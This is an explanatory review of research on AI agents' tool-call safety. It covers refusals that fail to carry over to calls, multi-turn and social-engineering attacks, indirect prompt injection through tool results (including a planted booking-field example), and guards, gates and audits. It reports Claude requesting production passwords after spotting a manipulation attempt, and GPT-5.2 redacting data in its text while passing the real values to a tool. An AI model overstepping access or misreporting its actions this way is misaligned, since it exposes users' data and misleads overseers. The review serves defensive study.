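The program judged the agent's last message, after all the calls had ended. Some of the 219 agents may therefore have opened a record, noticed that it was confidential and declined to pass it on. In 167 cases the agent made exactly one forbidden call, as it would if it looked once, found patient records and then refused. Cartagena and Teixeira, however, consider a single call hard to explain as exploration. Looking up the records may still break privacy law, though it does much less harm than handing them over.

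Nawal and colleagues avoid this ambiguity. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches web pages and harmful requests that each included the address of a relevant page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused the request in the same turn, before seeing the page, so its words contradicted its call. However, fetching a public page does little damage by itself, and none of these tests involved write calls such as a cancellation.

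Refusals in *Mind the GAP* were detected by matching phrases such as "I cannot", which sounds fragile but probably made the count too low. When GPT-5.2 judged a subset of the messages, it agreed with the program 97.1% of the time, and in 135 of the 140 disagreements the program had been the stricter of the two. (GPT-5.2 was also one of the models under test, so it was not an ideal judge.)

A bigger problem is that the mock tools returned everything they held, whatever the query, and never checked who was asking. A model might reasonably expect a real clinical database to check permissions. In one reasoning trace, Claude identified a manipulation attempt, resolved not to help with it, and then requested four production passwords and keys anyway, on the grounds that the access controls would block the request if it wasn't allowed. The prompt encouraged this assumption, since every version included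 instructions for what to do "if a tool call is denied". The same behaviour would be a nuisance in a company with working access controls, but it could have been a disaster at PocketOS, where one token gave access to everything.

The definition of a forbidden call was also broad. In four of the six fields, it covered any call to a tool that opened sensitive data, regardless of the call's arguments. Even on the legitimate requests, 3.8% of all runs and 14.2% of DeepSeek's contained a "forbidden" call. In one of DeepSeek's runs, it only had to check a logging setting, but it also read the whole configuration file, including secrets. This is over-calling, which may also explain some of DeepSeek's failures on the harmful requests.

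Cartagena and Teixeira also report that the models differ much less in safety if one counts only runs with at least one tool call. Under the neutral prompt, 11% to 24% of those runs were safe, with Claude highest. They conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools. But not calling a tool is often the right response to a request for forbidden records, so this calculation excludes the runs in which a model behaved best. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate runs, but this doesn't show whether its advantage came mainly from avoiding tools, because a model that never used its tools would also make no forbidden calls.

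### Whether tools weaken refusal

Testing whether tools make a model more compliant requires sending it identical requests with and without tools. *Mind the GAP* didn't test this, because its agents always had tools. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a 2024 experiment by Kumar and colleagues that comes closer. A browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. But people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the result probably reflects the new wording as well as access to a browser.

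In experiments by Nawal and colleagues, models with access to a tool were still less likely to fetch a page when the user wanted it for a harmful purpose. They fetched the page in 95% to 100% of cases when the user wanted a summary, but for harmful purposes the rate ranged from 8% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Once a model had fetched the page, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average.

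Mistral-7B had the lowest rate of harmful calls among the seven models, but in 64.5% of the cases where it didn't fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from memory. A test that counted only harmful calls would rank it as the safest, even though its share of harmful answers was among the highest.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models. Both results compare a model with earlier ones from the same company, so they don't show how access to tools affects refusal.

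### Why training on text might not carry over

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model writes text and selects tools through partly separate internal processes. Human raters mostly judged text, so safety training shaped the text more than the tool calls. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its message while passing the real values to a tool.

A simpler explanation is that models may get plenty of practice in training at refusing chat requests and at calling tools, but little at refusing to call a tool. The gaps that Ross and colleagues found in popular training sets suggest this.

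Neither explanation means that text training has no effect on calls. The cautious prompt was only text, and it raised the share of runs without a forbidden call for all six models, by 15 to 42 points. Nawal and colleagues tested the effect of training directly. They fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, none of which involved a tool. In three models, this greatly reduced calls on new harmful requests:

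| Model | Fall in calls on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3-8B | 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 61.5 points |

All three models still called the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four partly or fully lost the ability to use the tool properly, so their results are little evidence about refusal. Each model had only one training run with one recipe, so this is a pilot study. Still, it contradicts the strong reading of *Mind the GAP*'s subtitle, that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls. Some text safety does transfer in some models, but an operator can't tell how much without examining the calls.

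### Requests spread over many turns

A user can also divide a harmful task among several messages that each look harmless, so an agent that judges every message separately has no reason to refuse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, measured how much this helps an attacker. They took 365 harmful tasks for agents with access to files, a terminal, a database, a web browser or a notes application, and had a language model turn each task into two to seven messages with the same goal. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the agent completed the task, and agreed with human judges 93.5% of the time.

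All six models completed more of the harmful tasks in the longer version, with an average increase of 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose by 27 points and GPT-5.2's by 14, to 51%. DeepSeek V3.2's rose by only 9 points, but it had little room to rise because the model had already completed about 80% of the tasks when they came in a single message.

The two versions differ in more than the number of turns, because about 70% of the rewritten tasks hid the harmful part behind an extra layer, such as an innocent name, instead of splitting it into pieces. The increase therefore combines the effects of disguise and length. To help separate them, Li and colleagues ran a follow-up on 70 tasks, inserting unrelated, simple requests between the original messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more of the harmful tasks as the conversation grew. Length alone evidently makes the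 model more likely to comply, though splitting the task into more steps had a larger effect.

*Helpful to a Fault* found the same pattern with an attacker that adapts to the agent's replies. This attacker got agents to complete substantially more illicit tasks than single prompts did.

Customer-service agents face a milder attacker, a customer who wants a refund that the rules forbid. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates such customers at an online shop with 33 tools. The agent's written policy explicitly prohibits what the customer wants. The customer can't see the policy, but has a plausible story, changes tactics when the agent resists, and eventually accepts a permitted alternative if one exists. A run fails if the agent makes a forbidden call or if the database ends up in the wrong state.

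| Model | No prepared story | Prepared story | Prepared story, after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

These failure rates overstate how often the customer got the forbidden refund, since an agent that refused it but then mishandled or refused the permitted one also counted as a failure. The increases from left to right are more informative because the scoring rule was the same throughout.

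In the last column, the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the extra failures to trust and rapport. They partly ruled out conversation length as the cause, because two of the models failed 57.2% of the time with the legitimate request and 39.9% of the time in conversations of similar length without it. Sending the policy again just before the attack didn't help. But the cause may be simpler than trust. Zhang and colleagues found that a model can rely more on its own earlier actions than on an accurate record of the task, so completing one request may make the model more likely to complete another.

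### Prompt injection

The requests discussed so far came from the user. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. OpenAI uses the term more broadly. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, it calls a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions a "direct" injection and an attack through material from a tool an "indirect" one.

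Indirect injection is possible because a language model receives data and instructions in one stream. When an ordinary program looks up a customer's name, it can send the command and the name to the database separately, so nothing in the name can act as a command. A model instead receives the operator's rules, the customer's message and the results of every call as one sequence of tokens. Labels in the sequence mark where each part came from, and developers train models to treat tool results as information rather than orders. These measures make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but don't rule it out.

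Suppose the airline's booking record has a free-text field for special requests, which outside travel agencies can fill in. When the agent calls `get_reservation`, whatever an agency wrote there enters the conversation along with the flight and the fare. If the text includes an instruction to change the contact address on the booking, the model may do so in its next call. A read-only lookup can therefore determine which write call follows.

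Telling planted instructions from useful ones is hard because users often want the agent to follow instructions it finds. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent to install a program by following the steps on the program's website. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents (2026)* reports a small controlled test in which agents acted on planted instructions in 90% of runs. Simple safeguards eliminated the unsafe behaviour in three other scenarios but reduced it by only 44% in this one, because the planted text resembled legitimate parts of the task.

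AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, set the pattern for measuring how agents handle instructions planted in tool results. It gives an agent ordinary jobs, such as handling email, making payments or booking travel, in simulated services. The researchers plant an attacker's instruction in the data that the tools return, then check whether the agent completed the user's job and whether it carried out the attacker's. They need both checks because an agent that ignored its tools would resist every attack but be useless. Cartagena and Teixeira note that each task has its own scoring function in ordinary code, so no language model has to judge the result. Researchers still use AgentDojo, for example in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), but the results for 2024 agents don't show how current ones behave.

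### Success rates in 2026

The best recent models resist most planted instructions. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests from August 2026, indirect attacks, which arrive in text from tools, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks, which come from the user. The two sets of attacks also differed in other ways, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap.

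Claude Opus 5 did better still in a test of browser agents, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If these count as independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 tries succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

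Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs only one success (pass@k), while the operator wants the agent to resist every time (pass^k). VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026, operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time.

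More than a fifth of the scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, which suggests that the weaknesses were concentrated in particular scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, with each independent attempt succeeding 17.8% of the time, at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded in each. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A success rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the setting and the number of attempts.

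Broader tests give higher averages. *INFUSE (2026)*, a benchmark from October, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised when judged by a language model, and 15.4% when judged by a program. It tested models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, without added defences, which probably explains much of the difference from the companies' figures. Results also varied a good deal between tasks.

Progress against prompt injection hasn't been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against such attacks, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In Gray Swan's test, however, Mythos 5 was harder to attack than Opus 4.8, at 2.6%, so the direction of change depends on the test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem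 may never be fully solved.

An airline's agent that obeyed only 2% of planted instructions would still affect 200 bookings if it read 10,000 records that each contained one. Most real records contain no such text, and none of these tests measures how many do.

### What safety tests leave out

Many safety tests don't check tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a 2026 survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the great majority of which evaluate text. The survey found none that scored refusals in text and tool calls together. Even some tests built for agents rely on the agent's text. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents (2026)* counts an attack as successful if the agent's final response doesn't refuse, so an agent that made the harmful call and then refused in its final response would pass.

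*$S^3$ (2026)* criticises most agent-safety benchmarks for treating the user's prompt as the only source of risk. It argues that the few that also cover memory and tool results still neglect what happens while a tool is running.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much three existing benchmarks miss. Their method, SafeAudit, works as follows:

1. A language model turns each unsafe case in a benchmark into a rule that would have prevented it, and the researchers reduce these to a compact set.
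2. A language model invents new scenarios for the same tools.
3. The agent attempts the new scenarios with the rules added to its prompt.
4. Any scenario in which the agent still acts unsafely counts as uncovered.

The main finding is that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, but the share varies widely by benchmark and agent model. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it was 52% to 70% in four environments from Agent-SafetyBench and 13% to 19% in four from AgentHarm. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, it was 28% to 46% with Qwen3-32B and 7% to 13% with GPT-5.

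The last comparison shows a weakness in the method. The benchmark had the same coverage for both models, so the results differed because of how well each agent followed the rules and applied them to new cases. When an agent ignores a good rule, the benchmark looks incomplete even if it covers the case. The uncovered share is better understood as the risk that remains after an operator has written down every lesson from the benchmark and given those lessons to a particular model.

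SafeAudit's scenarios don't assume a malicious user. In one, which falls between an honest mistake and an attack, a user asks the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded one, which may come from a fraudster. This can happen without a planted instruction if a link is somewhere the agent might pick it up.

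## Safeguards between the model and the tool

Every tool call passes through the harness, so an operator can stop a bad one there, whatever led the model to write it. Suppose the Denver customer's plans have simply changed. The travel insurance covers only health and weather, so the agent should decline, but it writes this call instead:

```
{"name": "cancel_reservation", "arguments": {"reservation_id": "QX7R2M"}}
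```

The call matches its schema and names a real booking. An airline can put several checks between the call and the booking system, each using different information.

### Limits on permissions

A permission check depends only on the caller, the tool and the records involved. The airline could give the agent a login that works only for the current customer's bookings. The agent then couldn't cancel a stranger's flight by using the wrong booking number, whether the model misread it, invented it or copied it from planted text. A limit like this would have protected PocketOS, whose agent found a token that gave access to the whole account.

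The Denver call passes, because the booking belongs to this customer and cancelling bookings is part of the agent's job.

Permission checks take almost no time to run, but somebody has to configure them, and people tend to loosen them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its coding agent's sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the machine, as safe but laborious. Each new capability needs configuring, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Anthropic also reports, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. An airline's agent has a short, fixed list of tools, so its limits should need much less upkeep.

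### Conditions in code

An enforcement gate can also check the facts of the booking. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such gates. A rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what happens if all of them hold. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the rule requires confirmation for any transfer to someone outside the family. A rule for the airline might be:

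```
rule @check_cancellation
trigger
  cancel_reservation
check
  !qualifies_for_cancellation
enforce
  stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A programmer writes `qualifies_for_cancellation` as an ordinary function, which can use the customer's request, the conversation so far and the proposed call. A rule can also ask the user, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider, instead of stopping the agent.

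The function can read the ticket's class and the time of booking from the lookup result, but it relies on the model for the customer's reason. The rule therefore blocks the Denver call if the agent recorded a change of plans, but allows it if the agent recorded "health".

In the counts published by Wang and colleagues, their rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that a coding agent tried to run in response to risky instructions, or 79%. They report that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The share of programs flagged rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent hadn't written the bug that the instruction asked for. In four other categories, the researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged all 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the same 25 kinds of risk that they tested, so the result doesn't cover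 risks that nobody anticipated.

For an agent that controls a robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task and modestly reduced success on safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds.

Rules written by OpenAI's language model o1 were less dependable. One covered only the sensitive files named in its examples. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

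### Guard models

A guard model is a second language model that judges each call before the harness runs it. Unlike a function that checks database fields, it can compare the recorded reason with what the customer wrote.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. It receives the user's request, the history of calls and results, the proposed call and the tool descriptions. It writes a short analysis, judges whether the request is harmful and whether the call stems from planted instructions, then labels the call safe, controversial or unsafe. The researchers trained it with GRPO and deducted a third of the reward for each wrong judgement.

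Researchers tested TS-Guard on 1,220 calls recorded from agents in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. Their scores imply that it missed 37 of the 352 unsafe calls and flagged 64 of the 868 safe ones. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, missed no unsafe calls but flagged 540 of the safe ones, which would make an agent nearly unusable.

These figures count "controversial" calls as unsafe. If an operator let those calls through, TS-Guard would catch 53% of the unsafe calls instead of 89%.

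What happens after an alarm matters as much as the alarm. One option is to end the task. Another is to send the guard's analysis back to the agent so that it can try something else. Mou and colleagues compared the two on AgentDojo, using the same guard:

| Agent and response to an alarm | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, end the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
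| GPT-4o, send feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, end the task | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, send feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Feedback kept almost all of the protection without reducing the number of completed tasks. It raised GPT-4o's completion rate, because the unguarded agent often pursued the attacker's goal instead of the user's. Both agents are old, and current models resist planted instructions much better, so a guard helps them less. Each check took 1.36 seconds, hundreds of times as long as checking a condition in code, and the feedback lengthened one agent's input by 36% and the other's by 89%.

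TS-Guard would probably allow the Denver call, because the customer is honest, nobody has planted malicious instructions, and the guard wasn't trained on refund rules. An airline would need a guard that also checks calls against its policy, but that guard could misread the policy in the ways reported in *PolicyGuard*.

### What a guard should not read

The guard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls, not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The explanations could otherwise persuade the guard to approve a bad call, and an instruction planted in a result could mislead the guard as well as the agent. Adding both kinds of text also made the guard worse at detecting calls that went beyond what the user had authorised.

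Without tool results, the guard can't check some of the facts behind an action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The guard is designed to block this because the user never named that job, but it can't determine whether an agent found a job's number in a search result or made it up. At the airline, a guard of this kind couldn't confirm that QX7R2M is the Denver booking or that the ticket has insurance.

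The guard first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons through whatever it flagged. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of bad calls missed, from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real calls in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few examples, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

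In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier code submission but hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the submission's history.

OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, can also use a reviewing model. In a test by Trajectory Labs that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer on. Against Claude models, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without their guard and none of 720 succeeded with it, so the guard explains little of the low success rate. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

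### Asking the user

Asking the customer to confirm can catch a call that would cancel the wrong one of two Denver bookings. Every earlier check would pass that call, because no database records which flight the customer wants to cancel. Confirmation works only if the question matches the call. The harness should build the question from the call's arguments and accept the answer for that call alone, because a model that misinterpreted the request may also describe the call incorrectly.

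Confirmation doesn't help with the forbidden refund. The customer wants the money and will gladly say yes.

People also approve requests without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so that rate isn't alarming by itself. The company therefore also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

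The guard blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the guard had allowed, so adding human review would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. Still, people would have to be far more careful with real projects to close that gap.

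An airline customer is in a better position than those testers because the question comes once, in plain language, and concerns their own flight. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people do object to some requests. The airline should ask for confirmation only before writes that are hard to reverse.

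### What is on by default

Anthropic cited the tester study when it made the guard the default. In the older Manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, the guard reviews them instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the starting mode for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283.

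The guard doesn't review file reads, or edits inside the project, which a developer can reverse with version control. If the guard blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Codex relies more on permissions. By default, OpenAI turns off network access and has the operating system confine the agent, typically to the current workspace. An approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask for approval. These requests go to the user unless someone turns on the reviewing model, as OpenAI does for its own use of Codex.

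Neither product's defaults contain an airline's refund rules, so a company that builds a customer-service agent has to supply those itself.

### Tools that can wait or be undone

The harness can also delay the effects of a call or make sure it can reverse them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does both. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight reservation fails, the software can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email.

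Atomix therefore treats effects according to whether it can reverse or postpone them. Reservations go through at once. Changes that can wait, such as those to local files, stay in a buffer. The software holds emails, payments and other irreversible actions. A group of calls then goes through these steps:

1. A small adapter around each tool records what the call reads or changes, and which type of effect it has.
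2. When no calls are outstanding, the software closes the group to new ones.
3. It waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive, so that two agents don't overwrite each other's changes.
4. If all is well, it releases the held actions. Otherwise it discards them and reverses the rest, starting with the latest.

If the airline can reinstate a cancelled booking, the Denver cancellation could run immediately while the harness holds the refund. If the seat goes straight back on sale, the harness should hold the cancellation too.

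In one test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have, for instance because a step had failed or timed out. This protection depends on developers labelling tools correctly. When the researchers wrongly labelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

Mohammadi and colleagues also gave every call on τ-bench's retail tasks a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, 57% of the tasks finished correctly with no leftover effects. A simpler method that restarts from saved checkpoints reached 53%, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the email test, however, the simpler method sent 40% of the unwanted messages.

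Atomix doesn't check whether an action is right. The mistaken Denver cancellation involves no fault or conflict, so it would go through unless the airline added its own condition for release. But holding a refund for an hour leaves time for a slower check to find the mistake.

### Blocked calls and attempted calls

A gate can block a forbidden call, but it may not make the model less likely to attempt one. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira ran the same requests with and without a gate that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. Under the neutral prompt, the gate reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 31 points (GLM-4.7). It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted a forbidden call. The largest difference was 4.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least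 10 to 13 points.

The paper concludes that a gate catches bad calls without changing the model's behaviour. The claim that it catches bad calls is well supported, but the experiment could hardly have detected a deterrent effect. The models had no information about the gate until it refused a call, and by then the run already counted as containing a forbidden attempt. The experiment did not measure whether a refusal discourages further attempts in the same conversation, or whether a warning in the prompt prevents the first one.

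Even so, adding a gate doesn't necessarily make the model behind it safer. Without the gate, under the same prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in roughly 70% of runs with a forbidden request. If a gate misses one such call in 20, about 3.5% of those runs will still cause harm. If the model attempts a forbidden call in 5% of runs, as Claude did under the cautious prompt, the same gate reduces the share of harmful runs to 0.25%, compared with 5% for training and prompting alone.

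This arithmetic assumes that the gate's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes. That is reasonable for a check on the booking date, but less so for a guard model, because a story that fools the agent may also fool the guard. A model may also take more risks if it expects a gate to stop it, as Claude did when it requested passwords and relied on the access controls to allow or block the request.

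### When every call is allowed

Most gates check one call at a time, so they can miss harm that appears only when calls combine. Suppose the agent uses the gap in the airline policy and upgrades an uninsured customer to business class in order to cancel the ticket. A gate that checks only the current ticket would allow both calls, because the upgrade does no harm by itself and the ticket really is business class by the time the agent cancels it.

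Tool calls that seem harmless individually can cause harm in combination. Cartagena and Teixeira describe an agent that queries a list of patients and then a database of medications. Neither query is forbidden, but together they may reveal which patients take which medications. Cartagena and Teixeira also cite an experiment in which attackers chained harmless-looking calls into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time.

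Code can catch a known sequence of calls if it keeps a record of them. A function in AgentSpec receives the whole history, so a programmer could have it block the cancellation of any ticket that the agent upgraded in the same conversation. But this only works for tricks that someone has anticipated. A guard with access to the history might detect an unfamiliar sequence, though it still has to judge each call before the later ones are made.

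A later audit covers the whole conversation and can apply rules that didn't exist when it took place. If the airline decides in December that upgrading in order to cancel is an abuse, it can search the year's conversations for cases. But rereading every conversation for every new rule is expensive. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model read each conversation once and write a factual account of about 1,100 tokens, without access to the rules that would be checked later. A second model then checked each rule using only that account.

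For eight rules on long conversations, this used about 50,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 240,000 for rereading. For a single rule, it used slightly more tokens than rereading.

The accounts worked well for some rules whose violations can't be detected from any single step, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. On four such rules, the checker ranked a violating conversation above a compliant one 78% of the time, compared with 71% when the same model reread the conversations. With false alarms limited to 10%, the checker found 60% of the violations. That rate is useful for spotting a pattern across thousands of conversations, but much too low to establish that any one conversation followed the rules.

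For rules that depended on what a message said, rereading was clearly better. The mistaken Denver cancellation is probably such a case, because the evidence is a mismatch between the customer's words and the reason the agent recorded. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original conversations, because later checks will lack any fact that the account leaves out.
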